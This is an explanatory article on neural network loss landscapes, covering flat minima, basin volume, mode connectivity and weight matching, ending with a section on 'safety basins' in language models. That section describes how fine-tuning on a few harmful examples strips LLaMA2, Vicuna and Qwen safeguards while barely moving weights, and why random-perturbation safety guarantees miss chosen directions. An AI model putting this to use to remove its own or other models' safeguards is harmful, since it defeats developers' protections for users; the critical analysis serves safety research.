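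Researchers are still looking for a better measure of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a scale-invariant measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization, while noting that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they do so. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, calls the relationship between flatness and generalization subtle but concludes that the dynamics of training support the case for flat minima. The noise from small batches is strongest in steep directions, so it drives training out of sharp minima more readily than noise of equal strength in every direction would, although some kinds of label noise can reverse the effect. This explains why training finds flat minima, but it doesn't explain why they should generalize.

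### Width and volume

If one low-loss basin is 1 per cent wider than another in each of a million directions, it has

1.01^1,000,000 ≈ 10^4321

times the volume. Side by side on paper, the two would look identical. For GPT-3's 175 billion weights, a difference of one part in a billion in every direction would already change the volume by a factor of about 10⁷⁶. The drawing can also get the order wrong. A valley ten times as wide as its neighbour along the axis shown, but 1 per cent narrower in the other 999,999 directions, has far less volume.

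According to the volume hypothesis, training finds networks that generalize because such networks occupy most of the low-loss volume. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They "poisoned" networks by training them to classify the training images correctly and a second set of images wrongly. On photographs of house numbers, a poisoned network and a normal one both classified every training image correctly, but the poisoned one got 28.2 per cent of test images right and the normal one 97.1 per cent. Basins around minima that generalized well had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around minima that generalized badly. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of one they used elsewhere in the paper, a 9 per cent difference in typical width would produce that factor.

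Poisoned networks, however, are deliberately trained to generalize badly. Their small volumes explain why ordinary training doesn't find them, but not how well a typical network that fits the training data would generalize.

### Guessing the weights

One can test the typical case by drawing weights at random until a network fits all the training examples, a method called guess and check. With very small training sets, Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that such networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found instead that the guessed networks did worse in experiments with two classes and up to 32 training examples. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang et al. chose the starting weights and normalized the loss.

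Guessing soon becomes hopeless as the training set grows, so other researchers have used methods from physics to estimate how many networks have a given accuracy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that typical networks with perfect training accuracy did much better on test data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues also found evidence for the volume hypothesis in 2026, using larger training sets than Peleg and Hein did.

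Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a count of networks. Their program walked at random through the possible settings and kept a running estimate of how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. It used this estimate to steer away from common combinations, so that it also reached the rare ones. Some runs took more than three weeks. For their basic network, the test accuracies were:

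| Images | Training examples | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

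Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data are added, which would reconcile the earlier results. The shrinkage is clear for the clothing images, but for the digits it depends on how one measures the advantage. Measured as a ratio of errors, the advantage on the digits grew. The typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent remained better in every case, so volume alone does not account for how well these networks generalize.

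The network's width and depth may matter too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess and check generalizes worse with greater width and better with greater depth in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives another example in which larger volume does not mean better generalization. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, so it lies in a low-loss basin for those 600. It is far more accurate than a network trained on the 600 alone, but its basin is much smaller, and training on 600 images never reaches it. The sharper minimum therefore generalizes better, though volume correctly predicts which minimum training reaches. In two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, training sometimes ended in a basin smaller than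 those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues point out that this does not refute the hypothesis, because many small basins can have more total volume than one large basin.

### Local volume

Basin volumes are hard to measure, for a reason that three-dimensional experience does not suggest. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines the local volume of a trained network, called the anchor, as the size of a neighbourhood around it. This neighbourhood contains every setting of the weights that one can reach along a straight line from the anchor without the network's behaviour differing from the anchor's by more than a threshold. The paper mainly measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over many inputs and measured in nats.

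Some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, and they make the ordinary volume of a neighbourhood infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure a neighbourhood's size by the probability that a network's random starting weights fall inside it, which is always finite.

For ordinary volume, the estimator follows from a formula for star-shaped regions in n dimensions:

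volume = B_n × average of r(u)ⁿ

Here B_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1, u is a random direction, and r(u) is the distance from the anchor to the edge of the region in that direction. One samples some directions, finds each distance by repeated halving, and averages the n-th powers of the distances. In a million dimensions, the n-th power of a distance is 10^4321 times as large as that of a distance 1 per cent shorter, so the longest distance in the sample accounts for almost all of the average.

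Even that direction is usually far too short. Consider an ellipsoid in a million dimensions with half its principal radii equal to 1 and half equal to 100. A random direction has about half its squared length along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of

r = 1/√(½ × 1/1² + ½ × 1/100²) ≈ 1.41

The volume, however, equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the principal radii, which is 10. Nearly every random direction gives a radius of 1.41 to within a fraction of a per cent, so the measurements look reliable. But the resulting volume estimate is too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions that point almost entirely along the long axes. The estimator is correct on average only because these extremely rare directions give enormous values.

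To reach more of this volume, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for this oversampling. They identify these directions from the Adam optimizer's records of the size of each weight's recent gradients. Such an estimate exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude with a probability of at most 10⁻ᵐ, so when two methods disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

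For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one as

1 / 10^360,000,000

or about 12 zeros for every weight. The local volume shrank during training, as one would expect if the model was learning more and needed a longer description.

They also compared a normal and a poisoned image classifier, each with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned one, which generalized worse, ended with the smaller local volume. Its volume was larger for much of training, but fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the images used for poisoning also diverged strongly from the loss on other held-out images. The volumes differed even on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Without the correction for flat directions, one direction out of 1,000 almost entirely determined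 the estimate for the normal network.

Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, though they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think its strongest version, in which training selects low-loss networks exactly in proportion to their volume, is probably false. Gradient descent moves from a starting point rather than picking a network at random, so where it ends depends on the basin of attraction it starts in, which may be large even if the low-loss basin inside it is small.

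### Minima that are not bowls

Curvature and width both assume that a minimum looks roughly like a bowl. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* objects that generalization "is not just a question of broad basins". It introduces singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same function. The theory asks how fast the volume V(c) of nearby parameters within c of the lowest loss shrinks as c goes to zero. Apart from slower-changing factors,

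V(c) ∝ c^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary bowl with N weights, the region where the loss is within c of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √c. Its volume is therefore proportional to c^(N/2), so λ is N/2. Making the bowl steeper changes the constant in front but not the exponent.

The two-weight network from earlier gives a different shape if the desired output is 0 instead of 1. Writing x and y for the weights and dropping a factor of ½, the loss becomes

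L(x, y) = (xy)²

The loss x²y² is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross. At the centre of the cross, all the second derivatives are zero, so a quadratic approximation there is flat in every direction, but the loss rises as x⁴ along the diagonal x = y.

To find V(c) near the centre, take the square in which x and y run from −1 to 1. The loss is at most c where |xy| is at most √c. The share of the square where this holds is

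√c × (1 + ½ ln(1/c))

The logarithm changes so slowly that the exponent is ½. For comparison:

| Allowed loss c | Bowl, x² + y² | Straight valley, y² | Cross, (xy)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.1% | 0.79% |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem. Multiplying one layer by *a* and dividing the next by *a* scales all volumes by the same constant, which doesn't change the exponent.

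In Bayesian learning, m training examples largely rule out parameters whose average loss is more than about 1/m above the minimum. The volume that remains near a minimum is about m^(−λ), where λ is the minimum's learning coefficient. As m grows, the one with the smallest λ among equally good minima comes to hold nearly all the remaining volume, however steeply the loss rises around it. Ordinary training is not exactly Bayesian, so there is reason to expect it to find minima with low learning coefficients, but no guarantee that it will.

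Scherlis and Belrose measured how local volume changed with the threshold in Pythia 31M and found an exponent of about N/2, the same as for a bowl. Studies of the learning coefficient in real networks have found smaller values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect this is because they measured changes in behaviour rather than in training loss, or because the Gaussian distribution they used limits how much the flat directions can contribute.

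## Basins, barriers and paths between trained networks

Many drawings of the loss landscape show several valleys separated by ridges. Two networks that start from different random weights seem to end in different valleys, and plotting the loss along the straight line between them seems to confirm this. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged the weights of two image classifiers, which gives the midpoint of that line. The original networks classified 81.5 and 78.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The averaged network classified 0.13 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

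In 2018 two groups, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues, got around such ridges by joining independently trained networks with curved paths along which the loss stays low. Some researchers have since proposed the opposite picture, a single basin that looks like many only because different weights can represent the same network. That picture fits some very wide networks, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared.

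### Going round a ridge

The two-weight network from earlier, with the loss ½(uv − 1)², also shows how a ridge can disappear when dimensions are added. Without its ReLU, the network outputs uv for an input of 1 even when the weights are negative. The best settings then form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path from u = v = 1 to u = v = −1 must pass through a point where u or v is zero and the loss is ½, so the drawing of two valleys with a ridge between them is correct in this plane.

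If we add a second unit with weights p and q, the output becomes uv + pq. The network can now get from one valley to the other with zero loss all the way:

| Move | u | v | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower v and raise q by the same amount | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the sign of u | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower v and q by the same amount | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
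| Lower p | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit does the work while the first one changes sign.

For real networks, one can fit a simple curve between the trained weights w_A and w_B, such as

w(t) = (1 − t)² w_A + 2t(1 − t) w_M + t² w_B

The endpoints stay fixed. Each training step picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes the loss at w(t), and adjusts w_M to reduce it.

In *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) searched for a low-loss path between two networks without choosing a formula for the curve. They marked points along the straight line between the networks, ran gradient descent from each point while allowing only movements perpendicular to the line, and connected the resulting points. A line on a flat map has only one perpendicular dimension, but a line through the space of a million weights has 999,999 to search. Fort and Jastrzebski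 also found low-loss surfaces that connected about ten networks at once.

They explain these paths with a model in which the low-loss region consists of intersecting "wedges". Each wedge is long in nearly all directions and thin in a few, and the loss is the distance to the nearest wedge. In three dimensions, the wedges could be the three planes where one coordinate is zero. The points (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have zero loss, but their midpoint (½, 1, ½) is half a unit from the nearest plane. A path between them that turns at (0, 1, 0), where their two planes meet, has zero loss throughout.

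A valley drawn on paper looks like a narrow groove, close to a line. Two straight lines in a room nearly always miss each other, but two planes nearly always meet, because each plane is thin in only one direction. In general, two wedges that are each thin in s directions and long in the rest overlap in a region with about 2s thin directions. Fort and Jastrzebski counted about 300 thin directions around solutions for one small image classifier. In a space of a million dimensions, two such wedges would overlap in a region that is long in about 999,400 dimensions.

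The model also explains why each solution seems to sit in its own hole. A random step of length a from a point on a wedge ends about a√(s/D) away from the wedge, where D is the total number of dimensions and s is the number in which the wedge does not extend. With s = 300 and D = 1,000,000, this distance is 1.7 per cent of a, and nearly the same for every random direction. The loss therefore seems to rise evenly on all sides, although the wedge extends without limit in 999,700 directions.

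On a real network's path, the deviations from the straight line pointed one way throughout the first half and another way throughout the second, as they would if the path changed wedges in the middle. The agreement within each half is stronger evidence of this than the fact that the two directions were nearly perpendicular, since almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are. Fort and Jastrzebski designed the wedge model to reproduce known observations, including the connections between trained networks, so it does not explain why networks have such wedges.

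Ridges can also be real. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which limit the size of the weights in different ways. They proved that, if the network is wide enough, the zero-loss solutions within each optimizer's limits form a connected set. They also constructed a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon reach zero-loss solutions with no zero-loss path between them. They found low-loss curved paths between GPT-2 language models, whether the models were trained with the same optimizer or different ones.

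### Barriers on the straight line

A curved path shows that two networks belong to one connected low-loss region, but that region could have almost any shape. Researchers who want to know whether it resembles a simple bowl therefore look at the straight line. The loss barrier between networks A and B is

barrier = largest value of L((1 − α)A + αB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

as α runs from 0 to 1. Some papers subtract the weighted average of the two losses instead, which makes no difference when the losses are equal. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

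In 2020, Frankle and colleagues used barriers to find out when the outcome of training is settled. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random order of examples. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. For a 20-layer classifier of CIFAR-10 images, copies made after 3 per cent of training ended up linearly connected. For a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, it took 20 per cent. Except in very small networks, copies made earlier ended up with large barriers between them, even though they started from identical weights. Early in training, the random order of examples therefore helps determine which basin of attraction a network ends up in.

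### Swapped units

Part of the barrier between two networks comes from the arbitrary order in which we list their units. Consider a network with two hidden units, hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). It computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

Swapping the units gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. Halfway between the two settings, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. The straight line between the settings therefore passes through higher loss, even though both are the same network with its units renumbered.

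A layer of 512 units can be reordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts 10^55,109 reorderings for a 50-layer image classifier. A drawing with a handful of valleys leaves out nearly all of these reordered copies and can make two copies of one solution look like different solutions.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such permutations account for the barriers between most networks produced by ordinary training. If the units were put in the right order, no barrier would remain. The single-basin drawing comes from this conjecture.

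Testing the conjecture requires finding the right order of units among all those possibilities. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three methods. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the same examples. The second pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. Because the best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbours, the second method goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. The third and slowest method searches for an order that reduces the loss halfway between the networks.

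All three matching methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on MNIST digits. For 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifiers, matching the weights left a barrier at the usual width but removed it when the layers were much wider. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues list further failures, including some networks trained with unsuitable step sizes and a newer design with few permutation symmetries.

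These failures do not refute the conjecture, because the search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and may have missed the right one. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They also found barriers between networks early in training and inferred that training gradually produces connectivity. Sharma and colleagues later took the order that matched two fully trained networks and applied it to earlier versions of the same networks. At every stage of training, the error rate along the line between the two networks rose by only 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with about 70 for the unmatched trained networks. A good order therefore existed early in training, but matching the early weights had failed to find it.

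### A counterexample with four weights per layer

Even with a perfect search, permutations cannot connect every pair of good networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that decide whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square has x₁ below zero and x₂ above zero. Each has two hidden layers of two units. Both compute

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

which is zero where both conditions hold and negative elsewhere. The first network checks x₂ in its first hidden layer and passes x₁ on to be checked in the second. The other network checks them in the opposite order.

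There are only four ways to reorder the units, and each leaves a barrier. With the units in their original order, the hidden weights cancel at the midpoint and the output is −1 for every input. Swapping units within a layer cannot remove the barrier, because the two networks perform the same task in different layers.

The researchers chose these weights by hand, but the conjecture covers only networks that training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that connectivity must come partly from a bias in the training method, not just from the architecture. Connections among trained networks are therefore not enough to infer the shape of the whole landscape.

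### One basin for two networks, or for all

Matching networks in pairs doesn't show that they all share one convex basin. In a boomerang-shaped valley, a straight line from the bend to either tip stays inside, but a straight line between the tips leaves the valley. Sharma and colleagues distinguish a weak property, in which each pair of networks has an order that connects it, from a strong one, in which each network has a single order that connects it to all the others. The single-basin drawing is accurate only if the strong property holds, and they argue that earlier experiments tested only the weak one.

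Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. This barrier fell as the networks got wider but remained much higher than when they matched A directly to B. The remaining barrier could mean that the three networks have no common basin, or that the matching method is not good enough to put them in one. They conjecture that sufficiently wide networks have the strong property, meaning that they can all be matched into one basin.

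Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, proposed a shape in between, like a starfish. Two points in different arms may have a ridge between them, but straight lines from the centre reach every point without leaving the starfish. To look for such a centre, they trained 50 ordinary networks and then a "star model". At the start of each pass through the data, they matched the units of all 50 to the star model. At each step, they chose one of the 50 at random and adjusted the star model to lower the loss at a random point on the line between them. They then measured barriers to new networks that had played no part in this:

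| Images | Network | Barrier between two ordinary networks | Barrier between star model and new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 4.63 | 1.73 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 5.95 | 2.79 |

The star model was much better connected than an ordinary network, and using more source networks improved it further. But most of the remaining barriers were too high to treat as zero. The barrier of 2.79 on ImageNet is large, given that a network assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes would have a loss of 6.9. The ImageNet star model also had almost twice the training loss of an ordinary network, so it was not one of the best solutions.

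### Very wide networks without matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of independently trained networks without first matching their units. At 16 or 32 times the usual width, the averaged networks were on average 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Accuracy stayed high even when they shuffled the units at random before averaging. These results cast doubt on the earlier assumption that width helps because it provides more permutations to choose from.

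A short calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the first layers of networks A and B turn an input into activations a and b, and the first layer of the averaged network produces ½(a + b). If W_A and W_B are the next layer's weights, the averaged network computes

½(W_A + W_B) × ½(a + b) = ¼(W_A a + W_B b + W_A b + W_B a)

The last two terms apply each network's weights to the other's activations. If both terms are close to zero, the averaged network runs the two originals side by side and adds their results, halving the total again at each layer. After ten layers, its scores are 1/512 of the originals' average scores. The same class still scores highest, so accuracy barely drops, but the network's confidence is far too low. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the scores by the same number.

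According to their analysis, the effect depends on each network's weights responding to only a few directions. In a wide layer, two small sets of directions are likely to be nearly perpendicular to each other, so each network's weights respond only weakly to the other's activations. Weaker weight decay made the weights respond to more directions, and the connection disappeared.

A low barrier of this kind is poor evidence for a single basin. The loss still rises along the line before the scores are corrected, so the original landscape has a ridge. The network in the middle also combines two solutions, rather than being another version of a solution they share. The experiments used only small image datasets, and networks of ordinary width did not behave this way.

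### Rotations in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have more symmetries than permutations. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Before each reading, the network rescales the vector by a factor that depends only on its length, once the weights have been slightly rewritten. Rotating all these vectors together therefore leaves the output the same, provided the weights that read and write them are adjusted to match. Rotations of a 512-dimensional space have 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 degrees of freedom, so the equivalent networks form a continuous surface with at least that many dimensions, whereas permutations only give separate copies.

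The attention mechanism, which lets each token draw information from others, has a further symmetry. How strongly one token attends to another depends on two weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, so that the two cancel in the product, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues used these symmetries to match small transformers. They adjusted the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss on the path between the two models. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without matching, 0.45 with permutations alone and 0.00 with both permutations and rotations. For two small GPT-2 models, the barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

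In June 2026, Li and Shen extended this to models with billions of weights by transforming both models instead of only one. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text. For a language model, a barrier of b multiplies the perplexity by eᵇ. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching | Rise in perplexity after matching |
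|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 4.6 times |

The two largest pairs have very different barriers, so size alone does not determine them. The models in each Pythia pair were trained on nearly the same text, one with duplicates and the other without, while the Hugging Face models were trained on different datasets. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training all affect the barriers.

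They also prove that any match found by transforming both models can be achieved by transforming only one. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18, because the search found a better match. Any barrier measured after matching is therefore an upper limit on the lowest barrier possible.

Matching gave a low barrier on Wikipedia text, but the averaged model still answered questions less accurately than the original. The original Pythia-1B answered 83.9 per cent of one set of science questions correctly, compared with 64.4 per cent for the average with matching and 35.5 per cent for the average without it. On another set of questions, the original scored 56.7 per cent and the matched average 37.2 per cent. Li and Shen fitted the transformations to Wikipedia text, without using any such questions, and expect more training to help.

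### Just inside the endpoints

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, looked for the best point on the line between two networks, whereas research on barriers concentrates on the worst. They trained 100 CIFAR-10 classifiers at each of several widths and matched them in pairs. At 16 times the usual width, moving a network a tenth of the way towards its partner raised its test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, a small but very consistent gain. When they removed 95 per cent of the weights, which made the networks much less accurate, the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

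The direction of the move matters. Moving towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points on average, and an equally long move in a random direction hardly changed it. The gain disappeared when a random half of the partner's weights were reflected, so that each was as far from the first network's weight as before but on the other side. These networks could still improve in a particular direction that random steps would practically never find, whereas the usual drawing shows a trained network at the lowest point of its valley, where every step away makes it worse.

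### What a connection says about behaviour

Networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and barriers between them sometimes reflect this. Juneja and colleagues showed in 2022 that copies of one pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the same task, could fall into separate clusters. Models within a cluster were linearly connected, but barriers separated models in different clusters. On tests designed to tell their strategies apart, models in one cluster relied on which words appeared, while those in another relied on sentence structure.

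Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues examined this under controlled conditions in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). They count two networks as using the same mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. To produce networks with different mechanisms, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image so that its position revealed the correct label. A network trained on these images relied on the box, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they moved the boxes at random. The boxes did not affect a network trained without them.

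They found no low-loss straight line between the two networks, even after matching units, but they easily found a low-loss curve. A curved path can therefore lead from a network that recognises objects to one that detects a box while the training loss stays low. The network's behaviour on images with misplaced boxes changes somewhere along the path, but the change can't be seen in the training loss.

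Lubana and colleagues argue that if two networks lack a linear connection, after allowing for symmetries, they must use different mechanisms. The two hand-built networks that check x₁ and x₂ in different layers are an exception, unless moving a check between layers counts as a symmetry. They compute the same function, so they respond identically to every change of input. In practice, a barrier may also remain because the matching method failed to find the right order of units. A barrier is a reason to look for a difference in behaviour, but it does not prove that there is one.

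Networks with different mechanisms could still be linearly connected, so the argument does not work in reverse either. This limits what one can conclude about fine-tuning, which often produces a model linearly connected to the original. Lubana and colleagues warn that a network that relies on a misleading cue may keep relying on it after fine-tuning on data without the cue. Their fine-tuning method deliberately puts a barrier between the old network and the new one, and in their experiments it reduced reliance on such cues more effectively than other recent methods.

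## Safety claims based on random perturbations and random tests

Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Developers want to know how much a model's weights can change before this happens, and how often an unusual request will get past the safeguards. They can't try every setting of the weights or every request, so they sample some at random. Even if all the samples are safe, they don't prove that the whole region they came from is safe, though they can seem to.

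### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna) along random lines and across random planes. They first rescaled each layer's part of the direction to the length of that layer's weights, so a step of α = 0.5 changes each layer by half its own length. At each point, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and searched the answers for common refusal phrases. The attack success rate, S, is the percentage of requests whose answers contained none of these phrases.

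For all four models, S stayed low near the original weights and then jumped. On a plot this looks like a flat floor with steep walls, which they named the safety basin. They summarised it in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), over points where S(α) < S_max

Here α is drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, and S_max is 100. The score is an average over three random directions, because using up to eight hardly changed it. Such agreement is expected in a space with billions of dimensions, and it is weak evidence about directions that someone chooses.

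Read literally, the formula also leaves out every point where all requests succeed. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, the same as one that refuses everything up to 0.5. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work. Later papers draw broader conclusions from the score. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats it as a measure of the basin's volume and uses 100 directions, which reduces the sampling error, but all of them are still random. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a score of 56.1 as evidence that its method makes safety robust to both noise and adaptation.

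### Unsafe models inside the basin

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples, and both models lost most of their safeguards. Vicuna had the lower VISAGE score (73, compared with 85 for LLaMA2) and was slightly easier to attack. After the mildest fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 89 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 85 per cent on LLaMA2. The researchers took this as evidence that the score predicts the risk of fine-tuning, but with only two models, a meaningless score would rank them correctly half the time. When they added safe examples to the harmful ones, both models kept refusing harmful requests. They concluded that harmful fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin, and that a model stays safe as long as it stays inside.

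Random directions show almost nothing of a training path, so the paper had to plot this one along the direction from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. The basin wall on that plot therefore differs from the wall on the random-direction plots. The paper's conclusion is true by definition if "inside the basin" means "where the model is still safe", but false if it means "no farther from the original weights than harmless random changes".

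The distances come from *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025). They treated the basin of Qwen2.5-7B as extending to random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. The model has about 7 billion weights, so the total length of such noise is 0.003 × √(7 billion), or about 251.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
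| Random noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| Further training by the model's developer | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

In their experiments, fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly broke the safeguards, although it moved the weights only about 1/3,500 as far as the noise did. The developer's further training moved the weights 2,100 times as far as the harmful fine-tuning did, yet preserved safety. The direction of the movement, rather than its distance, can therefore explain the loss of safety. With 7 billion weights, a step along the gradient has, to first order, about 84,000 times the effect of a typical random step of the same length.

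### Most directions and the worst direction

Chen and colleagues call the view along random directions the most-case landscape. It had a flat floor for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the floor was wider in larger models. The worst-case landscape follows the most damaging direction they could find. Every ability they tested had collapsed by the smallest step plotted in that direction.

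Fine-tuning directions fell in between. Along the direction of the developer's further training, the basin looked much like that of a random direction, while fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data gave a narrower one. Along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, the model lost its safety early but kept its other abilities. A change in a chosen direction can therefore remove a model's safeguards without making it less capable.

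How flat the basin's floor looks depends partly on the scoring. Peng and colleagues had found that abilities other than safety declined gradually, without a basin. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring: they marked answers right or wrong, while the earlier work used likelihoods, which change smoothly. A pass-or-fail score stays flat until an answer flips, so it can hide a shrinking margin. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring does not fully explain the basin, because noisy copies of the model still refused even though they worded their refusals differently.

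They also put a number on "most". For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they report 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions leave the safety score perfect at a noise scale of 0.01. Each direction either passes or fails, so this is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. If only 90 per cent of directions were safe, the chance that 44 random ones would all pass is 0.9⁴⁴, just under 1 per cent. Forty-four passes would therefore be enough to support the claim, in ten dimensions or in 7 billion. (Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples.)

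The bound covers directions drawn from the same Gaussian, at the same scale, for one model and one benchmark. It can't cover a direction found by search, because random samples almost never come near it. Raising the share of safe directions from 90 per cent to 99.9999 per cent would not change the point at which performance drops sharply in the worst-case direction.

The scale of 0.01 is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the safety score stays perfect only up to 0.001, and the theoretical part uses 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

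### What the size of the basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also apply a theorem that limits the damage from fine-tuning in any direction, including the worst. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, and the noisy copies have an average safety score of p, where 1 is perfect. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance D,

average score of noisy copies after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

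where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations.

Random noise gives some information about the worst direction, but only over a short distance, because noise with a total length of 251 moves only about σ = 0.003 along any single direction. Suppose all the unsafe settings lie behind a flat boundary, which is the worst case the theorem allows. If the boundary were closer than 1.28σ, or 0.0038, more than 10 per cent of the noisy copies would land behind it. When 90 per cent of the copies are safe, the boundary must therefore be at least that far away, but it need not be any farther. A basin with a radius of 251 guarantees safety only to a distance of about 0.004, and the harmful fine-tuning in the table went 18 times that distance.

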